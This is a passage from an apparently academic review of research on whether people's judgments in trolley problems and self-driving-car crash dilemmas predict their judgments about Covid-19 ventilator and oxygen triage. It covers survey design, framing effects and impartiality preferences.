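Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2021), in *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis*, used dilemmas closer to rationing. In May 2020 they recruited 15,420 people from ten Latin American countries through social media, 94% of them in Argentina. That October they added 1,300 people in the United States, matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants rated a version of the trolley problem and five pandemic dilemmas on a sliding scale from "completely wrong" to "completely right". In the ventilator dilemma, an ethics committee decides to give priority to patients under 30 instead of first come, first served, even when older patients have the same chance of recovery.

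Participants also completed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which Guy Kahane and colleagues published in 2018. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall, and the scale measures two attitudes associated with it. Instrumental harm is a willingness to hurt some people in order to help more. One of its four statements is that torturing an innocent person is permissible if necessary to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. Impartial beneficence is equal concern for everyone's wellbeing. One of its five statements is that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone whose kidneys have failed. A consistent utilitarian would score high on both, but most people are not consistent utilitarians. In Latin America, the correlation between the two attitudes was only 0.13.

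Answers to the trolley problem reflect both attitudes, but they reflect willingness to harm (instrumental harm) more than concern for everyone (impartial beneficence). Instrumental harm correlated 0.26 with approval of diverting the train and 0.39 with approval of pushing someone in front of it. For impartial beneficence, the correlations were 0.11 and 0.10.

Navajas and colleagues concluded that people who accept instrumental harm tend to favour giving the young priority for ventilators, while people high in impartial beneficence tend to oppose it. They used principal component analysis, which looks for answers that tend to rise and fall together, and found two combinations that chance could not explain. People who scored high on either one put public health ahead of privacy, business and loyalty to a friend. The first combination, "human life expectancy", also included support for giving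 ventilators to the young and for allowing painful animal experiments to speed up a vaccine. The second, "equitable public health", included opposition to both. In the American sample, instrumental harm correlated 0.20 with the first combination, and impartial beneficence correlated 0.39 with the second.

This opposition comes partly from the method, which requires its components to be statistically independent. Once one component counts all five answers positively, as the first did in Latin America, the next has to count some of them negatively. The American results are more persuasive because the first component there, which explained the most variation, set public health against priority for the young.

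A measure can also correlate with a combination of five answers without correlating with the ventilator answer. In the paper's example, national death rates from Covid-19 in Latin America correlated with both combinations, but their correlation with ratings of the ventilator decision was only 0.01.

Navajas and colleagues do not report the direct correlation between trolley and ventilator ratings, although they have published their data. A rough calculation suggests why it could be small. Suppose that approval of priority for the young correlates 0.2 with instrumental harm and −0.2 with impartial beneficence. (These two figures are invented.) If the two attitudes are treated as unrelated, the correlation they create between diverting the train and favouring the young is:

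0.26 × 0.2 + 0.11 × (−0.2) ≈ 0.03

The same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.06 for pushing someone in front of the train. The true correlations might be larger if other influences, such as a general willingness to approve of drastic action, affect both answers.

Even the direct correlation would not answer the main question. The trolley problem was about the number of people saved, whereas the ventilator dilemma was about their age. Someone can think that five lives outweigh one and also that age should not count, so a weak correlation would not show whether people who spare the young on the road also favour them in hospital.

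### Trolley answers and real behaviour

Trolley problems and decisions about who gets a ventilator differ in both the moral question and the setting. Other experiments kept the choice between harming fewer and harming more, but made the harm real or apparently real. Trolley answers should carry over more easily to these experiments, but they did so only in part.

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018), students rated ten sacrificial dilemmas. A week or two later, 192 of them came to a laboratory and saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine. They were told that five mice in one cage would receive a painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds, unless they pressed a button to send it to a single mouse in the other cage. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students only read a description of the situation, and 34% of them said they would not press the button,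 compared with 16% who did not press it in the laboratory.

The earlier ratings predicted choices about the imaginary mice (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 means no relationship) better than choices about the real ones (1.35). Only the first result was statistically significant, and the authors concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for behaviour. But Evans and Brandt (2019) noted in a commentary that the two results came from separate samples. The published figures imply a 95% interval of about 0.66 to 2.74 for the real mice, which includes 2.14, and a difference this large between the two odds ratios could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.36). Bostyn and Roets (2019) replied that their case also rested on other findings, including the higher rate of sacrifice in the laboratory. However, that higher rate is a difference in averages, which doesn't show whether individuals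 are consistent.

The researchers later replaced the mice with people. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025), 794 participants across two studies had to decide whether two people or a third person would receive a painful electric shock. This time the shocks were real. The researchers report that answers to traditional dilemmas moderately predicted what participants did. Dries Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest".

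Each participant then faced the same choice again, after watching the first shocks. About a third switched, mostly to share out the pain. Bostyn writes that the first decision gave no information about the second. This is compatible with two-thirds of people repeating their choice, because if 80% of people choose one option in each round and their second choices are unrelated to their first, 32% will switch. Participants also gave reasons that a standard trolley problem doesn't allow for. One thought the pair would suffer less because they had each other, and another did not want to overrule fate.

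In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) found that some consistency can last for years. He recruited 301 people who had answered six hypothetical trolley problems four or five years earlier. In the new task, the trolley threatened to destroy other participants' one-dollar bonuses, and one randomly drawn scenario determined who was actually paid. People who had always chosen to lose fewer lives were 13 percentage points more likely to always choose to lose fewer bonuses, after adjusting for traits such as age and sex. But in some scenarios one track was empty, so participants could save the bonuses without anyone losing money. When Dickinson counted only scenarios with bonuses on both tracks, the difference fell to 7 points and was no longer significant on a conventional two-sided test. More than 80% of people always minimised the loss in those scenarios, which left little variation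 to predict.

### Interpreting the correlations

People can give the same trolley answer for different reasons. Conway's *What Do Moral Dilemmas Tell Us?* discusses the finding that people with psychopathic traits approve of sacrifice more often than others do. When researchers added dilemmas in which causing harm does not lead to a better outcome, they found that people with these traits were less troubled by causing harm but also less concerned about outcomes. Such a person and a committed utilitarian might both push the man off the bridge, yet they could run an overcrowded hospital very differently.

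Quinlan and Cohen (2025) argue in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that researchers can infer a principle from a trolley answer only by assuming that people reason in just two ways, that each way always leads to the same choice, and that nobody makes mistakes. If half of a sample would turn the switch, the sample could be split evenly between utilitarians and their opponents, or people could be answering at random. A strong correlation between trolley and ventilator answers would therefore not prove that people were applying one principle to both. A weak correlation would not prove that they had no principles either, since a consistent person may see a morally relevant difference between the cases.

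On average, the nurses accepted 2.29 of the three trolley sacrifices but only 0.62 of the three trials. These averages could have differed even if the two sets of answers had been strongly correlated.

A psychologist who wants to know whether people's underlying opinions are connected should use the corrected correlation, which for the nurses was 0.17 and might be as high as 0.50. Someone who wants to predict a person's next answer from only a few earlier ones has to use the uncorrected correlation of 0.098. For two yes/no questions that each split people evenly, a correlation of that size would allow a correct guess about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Asking more questions would help only a little. With twelve items in each scale instead of three, the nurses' reliabilities should rise to about 0.86 and 0.83, but an underlying correlation of 0.17 would still produce an observed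 correlation of only about 0.14.

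## Experiments that put the same choice in different settings

The railway and vaccine questions in the Norwegian studies differed in much more than setting. Matched scenarios remove most of the other differences. A researcher writes two versions of the same choice, one set on a road and one in a hospital, and keeps everything else as similar as possible. Each respondent receives one version at random. If the two groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the setting is the most likely cause.

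This reasoning works only if everything except the setting stays the same. Both versions need the same number of people on each side, the same facts about them and the same chances of death. The decision-maker must also take the same kind of action in both, whether killing someone, withholding help or withdrawing it. The question must match too, since people may answer differently when asked what a doctor should do and what a doctor is permitted to do.

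### An oxygen tank and a fire engine

In *Trolleys, Triage and Covid-19*, Kneer and Hannikainen (2021) ran three online studies with a total of 2,298 American adults. In April 2020, they gave each of 906 people one of three cases about coronavirus patients who would almost certainly live with extra oxygen and die without it. In Redirect, an oxygen tank is on its way to a hospital where one patient needs it, but it could go to a nearby hospital where five do. In Withdraw, the single patient is already using the tank. In Jeopardize, a frail essential worker could fetch a tank for the five but would probably catch the virus and die. In Redirect, 87% thought the five should get the oxygen, compared with 60% in Withdraw and 62% in Jeopardize.

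These figures show that people support saving the greater number in a hospital. To test whether they support it more there than elsewhere, Kneer and Hannikainen wrote two matching cases about house fires and recruited another 487 people in May 2020. In one, a fire engine on its way to a small fire could go to a larger one instead and save more lives. In the other, the crew is already fighting the small fire and would have to stop. Each participant judged one oxygen case and one fire case, in random order. The table gives the share who favoured saving more people, counting only each person's first answer.

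| | Oxygen for Covid-19 patients | Fire engine |
|---|---|---|
| Redirecting help that is on its way | 87% | 65% |
| Withdrawing help already in use | 53% | 64% |

The 22-point difference for redirecting is far too large to be due to chance, but the 11-point difference for withdrawing, in the opposite direction, is not statistically significant. Across both kinds of case, the setting had no significant effect. Kneer and Hannikainen describe their results as heightened support for utilitarian choices in triage, but the third study supports this only for redirecting. When asked what was morally permissible, people were less favourable to withdrawing oxygen than to withdrawing a fire engine.

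In the hospital, support for saving more people fell by 34 points, from 87% to 53%, when a patient was already using the oxygen. It fell by only one point when the fire engine was already in use. Respondents may have felt that a patient on oxygen has a claim to keep it, as Sulmasy and Sugarman argued about treatment in general, and that the residents of a burning house have no such claim to a fire engine. Whatever the reason, a model fitted to the fire answers would give prior use almost no weight and would badly overestimate support for taking oxygen from a patient. It would still predict the majority preference correctly, because a majority favoured saving more people in each of the four cases.

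Kneer and Hannikainen call withdrawal an "instrumental" sacrifice, in which the death is a means to saving the others. But the five patients need the tank, and would still live if the first patient somehow survived without it. Pushing a man off a footbridge is somewhat different, because his body is needed to save the others. The comparison is therefore better evidence about withdrawing treatment than about using people as means.

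The comparison case was also a house fire, not a car crash. A fire engine that can attend only one of two fires is a scarce resource, and nobody in either setting dies because a vehicle hits them. The study therefore tests whether judgments carry over from one allocation decision to another. Support differed by 22 points between the two emergencies, even though a rescuer chooses whom to help in both. Researchers have little reason to assume that support would be the same in a hospital and a crash, although the study cannot show how large that difference would be.

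### Order effects and motives

When the choice involved redirecting, people who judged the oxygen case first were more likely to favour saving the greater number in both cases than people who judged the fire case first. Kneer and Hannikainen suggest that the realistic hospital case changed how people then thought about the fire. Alternatively, people may have wanted to be consistent, so those who began with the fire case carried their lower support over to the oxygen case. Either way, asking about crashes and ventilators in one sitting could make the two sets of judgments look more alike than asking about them months apart.

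Everyone in the third study answered both cases, so the data could show whether a person's answer to one predicts their answer to the other. Kneer and Hannikainen reported the averages and the effects of order, but not this relationship.

To examine whether the same kinds of people favour sacrifice in different scenarios, all three studies used a questionnaire to measure participants' empathic concern, the tendency to feel for people in trouble. People with more empathic concern found sacrifice slightly less permissible in traditional dilemmas unrelated to medicine (a correlation of −0.09) but slightly more permissible in the triage cases (0.09). The reversal is statistically reliable, but each correlation accounts for less than 1% of the variation in answers. Empathic concern had no significant relationship with what people thought the decision-maker should do.

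The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which Navajas and colleagues also used, gave a somewhat clearer result. Willingness to harm some people to help a larger number correlated at 0.35 with favouring sacrifice in the traditional dilemmas and at 0.26 in triage. Equal concern for everyone's wellbeing correlated at 0.10 and 0.18, respectively. After adjusting for the overlap between the two attitudes, Kneer and Hannikainen found that equal concern predicted answers only in triage. This is a reason to expect a person's judgments to carry over imperfectly, because someone who cares about everybody but hates to cause harm might favour redirecting oxygen and refuse to divert a trolley. However, the traditional dilemmas and the triage cases also differed in content, so the medical setting itself may not explain these differences.

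### The pandemic and the role of realism

In their second study, Kneer and Hannikainen tested whether the pandemic had made people more willing in general to sacrifice some people to save others, which could explain why they favoured redirecting oxygen. They gave traditional dilemmas to 905 people, about half of them in May 2019 and the rest in May 2020. The share who favoured sacrifice was 62% before the pandemic and 63% during it. In their Bayesian analysis, the data were about 14 times as likely if the pandemic had made no difference as if it had made one.

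Antoniou, Romero-Kornblum and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced utilitarian willingness to violate personal rights during the COVID-19 pandemic*, did find a change, but towards less sacrifice. They gave 24 dilemmas to 125 older Americans in 2014 and another 133 in 2020, with an average age of 76. In the eight dilemmas that involved violating someone's rights for the greater good, the 2020 group gave 0.72 fewer utilitarian answers on average. The two groups did not differ significantly over all 24 dilemmas. The pandemic may have affected older people differently because they were at greater risk, or the groups may have differed for other reasons, since different people took part each time and only the first group received a gift card. Neither result can explain the gap between oxygen and fire engines, because Kneer and Hannikainen asked about both in the same month.

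Kneer and Hannikainen attribute that gap to realism. In spring 2020, people were hearing about overcrowded hospitals every day, and may have engaged with the oxygen scenario in a way they did not with the fires. But people in counties with many Covid-19 cases answered the triage questions much like people in counties with few, whereas one would expect their answers to differ if a nearby threat made the scenarios feel more real. Kneer and Hannikainen also did not ask participants how realistic they found each scenario.

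In *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* (Carron, Blanc and Brigaud, 2022), respondents imagined running a hospital department in eastern France. They could save five new patients only by taking a treatment from one patient in critical condition, who would then die. In one version, the five had a new coronavirus and needed oxygen, and in the other, they had an infection from contaminated water and needed antibiotics. The 140 people in the first experiment rated the coronavirus version as more likely to happen in real life (5.30 against 4.40 on a six-point scale), but they were no more willing to sacrifice the patient. A second experiment with 320 students had the same result.

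The students' choices did depend on whether the sacrifice seemed likely to work. They were more willing to take the treatment when the scenario said that doing so was certain to save the five and explained why nothing else would, although they did not find the act more appropriate. The same factor could have influenced the comparison between oxygen and fire engines. If readers thought that an oxygen tank was more certain to save five patients than a fire engine was to save the people in a burning house, that alone could have raised support for redirecting the tank.

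The two papers are easier to reconcile than Carron and colleagues suggest when they present their finding as a challenge to the realism explanation. All of the French scenarios involve taking treatment from a patient who already has it. Kneer and Hannikainen found no significant increase in support for that action either, only for redirecting a tank that was still on its way. The French scenarios were also all medical, so they varied how realistic a hospital case was but not whether the case took place in a hospital. Asking participants about redirecting both oxygen and antibiotics would be a better test.

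A medical setting sometimes makes no visible difference to people's judgments. In *The costs of being consequentialist*, participants judged either a footbridge dilemma or a vaccine dilemma, and 69% of each group rejected sacrificing one person to save more. Together with the withdrawal results, this suggests that the effect of a medical setting depends on what the decision-maker has to do in it.

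### Leaving the choice to chance

The third study in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021) used both a car scenario and a hospital scenario. In the first, 389 Americans read about an empty self-driving car that cannot avoid killing either one pedestrian on one pavement or two on the other. The car could also choose at random, with a 50% chance of each outcome. Another 372 people read about an algorithm that assigns medical staff to hospitals during the Covid-19 pandemic. Two patients in different hospitals need a specialist to insert a breathing tube, and only one specialist is free. One patient is 50 and has a 75% chance of survival, while the other is 59 and has an 85% chance. The algorithm could choose either patient or choose at random.

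67.6% of participants wanted the car to kill one person and save two, and 30.6% wanted a random choice. In the hospital case, 51.1% wanted a random choice, 32.0% chose the older patient, who had the better chance of survival, and 16.9% chose the younger one. Support for a random choice was about 20 percentage points higher in the hospital case than in the car case.

The difference cannot be attributed to the setting, because almost everything else changed as well. The car choice is between one death and two, so anyone who wants to save the most lives would choose the single death. The hospital choice is between two patients, and the usual principles conflict. The older patient is more likely to survive, but treating the younger one saves more expected years of life (0.75 × 30 = 22.5, compared with 0.85 × 21 ≈ 17.9, if survivors live to 80). The hospital description included ages and chances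 of survival, but the car description had no personal details. The wording also differed, since the car "kills" people but the algorithm "lets" a patient die. Finally, Covid-19 was in the news, while unavoidable crashes involving self-driving cars were not.

Bodenschatz and colleagues chose most of these differences deliberately. They wanted to know whether people would still randomise in a realistic case with no obvious answer, and they expected more people to do so in such a case. Their evidence shows that at least a substantial minority want a random choice in each setting, but not that people think chance is more appropriate in hospitals than on roads.

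The similarity of the patients could explain the whole gap. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, Arora, Savulescu and colleagues (2016) asked 109 people which of two newborn babies should get the last intensive care bed, and let them toss a coin instead of choosing. When one baby had a 60% chance of survival and the other 20%, 4% of people tossed the coin, but two-thirds did when one baby would live for 41 years and the other for 40. Support for a coin toss therefore varied by more than 60 percentage points within the same hospital setting. When the same people had to choose between sending a lifeboat to five drowning people or to one, 88 of the 90 who answered chose the five and two tossed a coin. A fair comparison with the car case would therefore need a hospital case in which one specialist could save either one patient or two others with the same prospects.

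### Choosing at random with real money

People might choose a random draw in a survey because it spares them a hard choice, so Bodenschatz and colleagues also studied the option in a German laboratory. Students earned an average of €8.70 by doing a tedious task. The researchers then formed groups of four, and one member of each group had to decide whether one person or two others would lose their earnings. The decider could also let a computer choose between these outcomes with equal probability. The losses were real for 50 deciders, while another 52 made the same choice knowing that everyone would be paid regardless.

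When the choice was hypothetical, 55.8% took the money from one person and 34.6% let the computer decide. When it was real, the figures were 48% and 46%. Bodenschatz and colleagues conclude that randomising is more appealing when the consequences are real, but with groups this small, the 11-point difference in randomising could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.24). The experiment is better evidence that some people still prefer to randomise when doing so costs real money. Letting the computer choose costs an average of 1.5 people's earnings, compared with one person's earnings under the other option.

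Two details suggest that the deciders were not just avoiding responsibility. They knew they would learn who had lost the money even if the computer chose. Also, 72 other students divided 100 points between the three possible decisions according to how moral each was. On average, they gave 45.1 points to randomising and 43.6 to taking one person's money, and half gave randomising their highest score. However, these students were judging small sums of money, while in the car case a random choice carries an even chance of killing an extra person.

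### A ventilator and a hospital bed

Judgments can change even when the setting is still a hospital. *Moral Judgments in COVID-19 Triage Dilemmas* (Hristova and Grinberg, 2023) reports a 2021 experiment in which 91 people in Bulgaria considered four decisions between two critically ill patients. Among the participants, 44 read that the hospital had one ventilator left, and the other 47 read that it had one intensive care bed left. The rest of the text was identical. In the first decision, both patients are 49, one arrived 20 minutes earlier, and the other has a much better chance of recovery. Participants rated their agreement with each way of choosing from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

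| | Ventilator | Bed |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient more likely to recover | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Treat the patient who arrived first | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Toss a coin | 1.5 | 1.5 |

People who read about a ventilator clearly preferred the patient with the better chance. Those who read about a bed did not rate that patient significantly higher than the one who arrived first. Hristova and Grinberg also sorted participants by the general principles they supported. In the bed group, 18 of 47 people put first come, first served above everything else, compared with 8 of 44 in the ventilator group. The researchers suggest that people associate beds with the ordinary rule for admitting patients and apply it where it does not fit.

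The sample was small and mostly female, and some of the differences were barely statistically significant. Even so, the settings in this comparison are the most closely matched of any here, because only the name of the resource changed. A model that learned from ventilator decisions how much arrival time matters might be wrong about how much it matters for beds in the same ward.

The two studies measured different things, so the very low ratings for tossing a coin do not necessarily contradict the finding that 51.1% wanted the American hospital algorithm to choose at random. Hristova and Grinberg asked participants to rate each option separately and included first come, first served, which also avoids comparing the patients' prospects. In their first decision, one patient was far more likely to recover than the other. The countries and wording also differed, so neither result measures how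 much people like lotteries in general.

### Age, killing and saving

None of these experiments tests whether age matters equally when a system kills someone and when it leaves someone untreated. Goodwin and Landy (2014), in *Valuing different human lives*, came closer to testing this. They wanted to explain why people say all human lives have equal value but usually put the young first when not everyone can live. In their first three studies, people saw individuals of different ages as more equal in their right not to be harmed or killed than in their claim to be helped or saved. Age made some difference even to judgments about killing, but it had a large effect on decisions about whom to save.

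If the same pattern holds for machines, age should count for less in a crash, where the car kills whoever it hits, than in the allocation of a ventilator. An age weight from crash data would then underestimate how strongly people favour younger patients. The strong preference for the young in the Moral Machine does not rule this out. Its respondents had to choose between lives even if they thought them equal, whereas most participants in *life and death decisions* (2020) preferred cars that ignore personal traits when they had that option. Moral Machine respondents may also have treated the crash as a question about whom to save, because the car was going to kill someone whichever way it went.

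Goodwin and Landy also found that although people put children before adults, they often put older children before younger ones. *Omnia*, a magazine of the University of Pennsylvania, describes a scenario in which several acutely ill people, including a 10-year-old, need a drug and there is enough for only one. Most people would save the 10-year-old, and the ages that people valued most were nine to 12. In later studies, Goodwin and Landy traced this preference to older children's relationships with others, the investment already made in their lives and their greater understanding of death. Relationships mattered most. A model with a single weight for being younger would choose a baby over a 10-year-old, so it would mispredict many of these people's choices even if it weighted children against adults correctly.

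### The experiment that is still missing

The missing experiment would use four versions of one choice between a younger and an older person, separately varying the setting and whether an automated system harms someone or fails to help them. On the road, either a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two pedestrians, or a self-driving ambulance can reach only one of two injured pedestrians. In the hospital, either a ventilation system must direct a leak of poisonous gas into one of two patients' rooms, or an algorithm must assign the only ventilator to one of two patients. In every version, both people have the same life expectancy, and the one who is harmed or not helped will certainly die while the other will certainly live. Respondents can choose the younger person, the older person or a random draw.

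The results might look like this, with invented figures for the share who would have the system spare or save the younger person:

| | Road | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The system must kill one of them | 60% | 58% |
| The system can save only one of them | 75% | 73% |

In the full table, moving the choice to a hospital lowers the preference for the young by 2 points, and saving instead of killing raises it by 15. A researcher who compared only the crash with the ventilator would find a 13-point difference and might wrongly conclude that people value youth more in hospitals. If the real figures followed this pattern, crash data would be a poor guide to ventilator decisions but a good guide to other decisions about whom a machine should kill. The experiment would need about 330 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, such as 65% against 75%.

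Comparing groups would test only population-level transfer. To test person-level transfer, the same people would have to answer both road and hospital questions. Preferably, they would do so weeks apart, with half starting in each setting, so that a wish to be consistent did not inflate the agreement. They would also have to answer some identical questions more than once, because people do not always give the same answer twice. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) has a suitable method. Its participants chose between two kidney patients in up to 10 sessions of 60 scenarios each. Six scenarios, three of them controversial, came up repeatedly. The researchers switched the patients' positions on the screen and reordered their traits so that participants would be less likely to recognise a repeated scenario.

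With repeated questions, the calculation is straightforward:

change due to setting ≈ share of answers that differ between settings − share that differ when the same question is repeated

Suppose 25% of people's answers change between the road question and the hospital question, but 18% change when people see the same road question again. Only about 7 percentage points would reflect the setting, and the rest would be ordinary inconsistency. Without the repeated question, all 25 points would seem to come from the change in setting.

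Testing whether road answers predict hospital answers would require more varied choices in both settings, with different ages, group sizes (one person against two or five) and chances of survival. The researchers could fit one model to the road answers and another to half of the hospital answers, then test both on the remaining hospital answers. If the hospital model were right 80% of the time and the road model 78%, the road data would be almost as useful as hospital data. If the road model were right only 60% of the time, comparing the two models' weights would show which traits the road model had weighted wrongly.

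## How wording, answer options and vividness change the answers

The missing experiment, which would compare crashes with the allocation of scarce resources, would offer a random draw in every version, because the available answers can change a result as much as the setting can. Suppose a crash survey allows only two answers, while a ventilator survey also allows a coin toss. If fewer people favour the young in the ventilator survey, the extra option could explain the whole difference. Researchers can also mistake the effects of wording or realism for an effect of the setting.

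### A third option in crash dilemmas

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked eight direct questions about how to program self-driving cars, one for each of the Moral Machine's factors except species. The question about age was whether cars should kill elderly people to save children or the reverse. They recruited 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, in samples that roughly matched the two populations. They randomly assigned 1,129 participants to choose only between the two groups, while the other 1,223 could also answer that cars should treat both groups equally.

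When people had only two options, 87.7% would save women rather than men. When they could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% wanted cars to treat men and women equally, and 77.3% wanted the same for young and old. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more people.

Chance determined who saw the third option, so nearly everyone who had to choose between men and women presumably wanted equal treatment too. At most 2.1% of people wanted cars to favour women, so at least 87% of those who wanted equality must have picked women when they had to pick someone. A forced choice can therefore produce a very large majority from a leaning that people would not want a car to act on. The majority was much larger than in the Moral Machine, where accidents differed in several ways at once and respondents spared women about 56% of the time.

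Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who created the Moral Machine, objected in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. They pointed out that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe equal treatment just as accurately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this objection. In a second study, they told 843 Americans that under the third option the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the trait. Most people still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%), social status (84.7%) and age (61.1%), but 53.1% wanted cars to spare people who obey the law over those who break it. On half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. Some of that drop may reflect the different sample, but the wording probably contributed.

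Bigman and Gray also asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger, while the other's also depended on traits such as age, gender and status. Most (89.9%) chose the first car. Because the second car combined several traits, someone who wanted age to count but objected to sexism had no suitable choice, so this result is weak evidence about age alone.

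Awad and colleagues also let Moral Machine users adjust a slider for each factor after the 13 dilemmas, with equal treatment at the midpoint, and 585,531 people moved at least one. The most common setting favored one side for species, number, age and obeying the law, and equal treatment for gender, fitness, swerving and whether the victims were passengers. The settings clearly conflicted with the crash answers only on social status. Users had tended to spare people of higher status in the dilemmas, but most often set that slider to equal treatment.

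The sliders' starting points weaken them as evidence of a preference about age. Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's crash answers, so someone who had spared the young began on that side and had to move the slider back to express a wish for equality. Awad and colleagues also analyzed the moved sliders separately, but those had started at estimates made the same way.

### Different populations, same forced answer

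In an illustrative population of 100 people, 60 want cars to treat young and old equally, 30 favour the young and 10 favour the old. A survey then makes all of them choose. The 60 split three to one, adding 45 people to the side of the young and 15 to the side of the old, and the survey reports that 75% favour the young. In general:

share choosing the young = share who favour the young + (share who want equality × fraction of them who choose the young when forced)

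Many other populations would give the same result. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Want equality | Favour the young | Favour the old | How those who want equality split (young/old) | Survey result for the young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 10 | 45/15 | 75% |
| 0 | 75 | 25 | – | 75% |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 25/25 | 75% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 75/25 | 75% |

In the second population, 75 people want the car to spare the young, while in the fourth nobody does. The survey cannot distinguish between these two populations, even if a million more people are asked the same question.

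Awad and colleagues argued that respondents who considered age irrelevant could have ignored it and chosen on some other basis, such as whether the car had to swerve. If they all did so, they would spare the young half the time, and the Moral Machine's effect of age would equal the share who favour the young minus the share who favour the old. But we still couldn't tell from that difference how many people want equality. It is 50 points in both the second and third populations, close to the Moral Machine's 0.49, although nobody wants equality in one and half the people do in the other.

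### Equality and impartiality

A car told to treat people equally could still steer in different ways. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the preference Bigman and Gray found is really a preference for impartiality, which they define, following the philosopher Bernard Gert, as not letting certain considerations influence a decision. Suppose a car is heading for a woman and can save her only by swerving into a man. A car that always stays on course and one that chooses at random are both impartial, because neither considers gender, but the first will kill the woman, while the second gives each person an even chance.

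Impartiality therefore has to be combined with a decision rule, and some rules work badly in particular cases. If a car is about to hit a mother and her child, and could save either by swerving into the other, a rule of staying on course would kill both. The car could instead rule out any option that causes an unnecessary death, then choose at random between the remaining options.

Paulo and colleagues tested three impartial rules on 102 people recruited online. The dilemmas set a child against an elderly person, a doctor against a homeless person, and a man against a woman. The third option was to do nothing, to choose at random or to alternate between the two kinds of victim from one accident to the next. Everyone answered all nine combinations. Participants chose the impartial option 76.1% of the time when it meant doing nothing, 67.0% when it meant choosing at random and 61.1% when it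 meant alternating. Support also depended on the trait:

| Trait | Car ignores the trait (Bigman and Gray's second study) | Car follows a specific impartial rule (Paulo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.6% | 89.5% |
| Social status | 84.7% | 73.5% |
| Age | 61.1% | 41.2% |

Support for ignoring age was 77.3% when the option was "treat equally", 61.1% when it mentioned killing and 41.2% when it named a specific rule. In the last case, a majority preferred to save the child. The samples differed and the last one was small, so wording may not explain the whole decline. Even so, these studies support a much firmer conclusion about gender than about age, because most people want cars to ignore gender however the question is put.

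The most popular impartial rule for cars, staying on course, has no good equivalent when two patients need one free ventilator, because doing nothing would leave both to die. A hospital that wants to be impartial has to use something like first come, first served or a lottery. A lottery cannot guarantee the greatest benefit to society, as Thomas et al. note in *Lottery or triage* (2025). Someone who wants cars to ignore age and stay on course may therefore reject a hospital lottery without being inconsistent.

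### Lives saved and lives lost

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing the same outcomes differently. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) traces the term to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose "Asian disease" problem (1981) is the standard example. A disease is expected to kill 600 people, and respondents choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read the same options described in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose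 the first programme.

The two programmes save the same number of people on average, so neither answer is wrong. The problem is that people's preference changes with the description. This change may be defensible if some readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, because the two versions then describe slightly different outcomes.

The Asian disease problem tests how wording affects choices about risk, but it doesn't say who the 600 people are. In *How Do People Value Life?*, Li, Vietri and colleagues (2009) examined whether wording also changes whose lives people put first. Participants rated policies for distributing vaccines in a flu epidemic, with each policy described by either the lives it would save or the lives that would be lost. To separate the effect of age from that of years left to live, the researchers gave some people in the scenario a normal life expectancy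 and others only two years because of an existing illness.

The second group helps distinguish people who count years left from people who count years lived. If a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old will both die within two years anyway, a vaccine gives each the same amount of extra life. Someone who counts years left should have no preference between them, while someone who counts years lived should still prefer the 20-year-old. When Li and colleagues described policies in terms of lives saved, participants judged them by the years of life gained. When the descriptions were about lives lost, participants gave priority to younger people based on how long each person had already lived. The researchers had predicted this pattern, reasoning that people think about what a person gains when they read about lives saved, and about how tragic a young person's death seems when they read about lives lost.

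Li and colleagues also cite an earlier survey by Maureen Cropper and others (1994), in which people considered saving one 20-year-old equivalent to saving seven 60-year-olds. If life expectancy is 80, a 20-year-old has only three times as many years left as a 60-year-old, so remaining years cannot fully explain the preference.

Two surveys could both find a strong preference for the young but imply different choices about a seriously ill young patient. A crash question that emphasises deaths may lead respondents to think about years lived, while a ventilator question about whom to save may lead them to think about years left. Both considerations favour the younger of two healthy people, but a model that had learned only a preference based on years lived could give the ventilator to a 20-year-old with two years to live instead of a 60-year-old with twenty.

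### General principles and particular patients

People can also give different answers to a general question and a specific one. Someone who says that all lives are equal when asked directly may still put the young first when asked which of 1,000 people at risk should get 500 vaccines. One hypothesis is that the general question makes people think about moral principles, while the specific one makes them think about using the vaccines efficiently.

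Bigman and Gray's results may differ from the Moral Machine's partly because Bigman and Gray asked about general policies, while the Moral Machine showed particular accidents. That doesn't explain why Bigman and Gray's own two groups answered differently, since both were asked general questions and only one was offered the third option.

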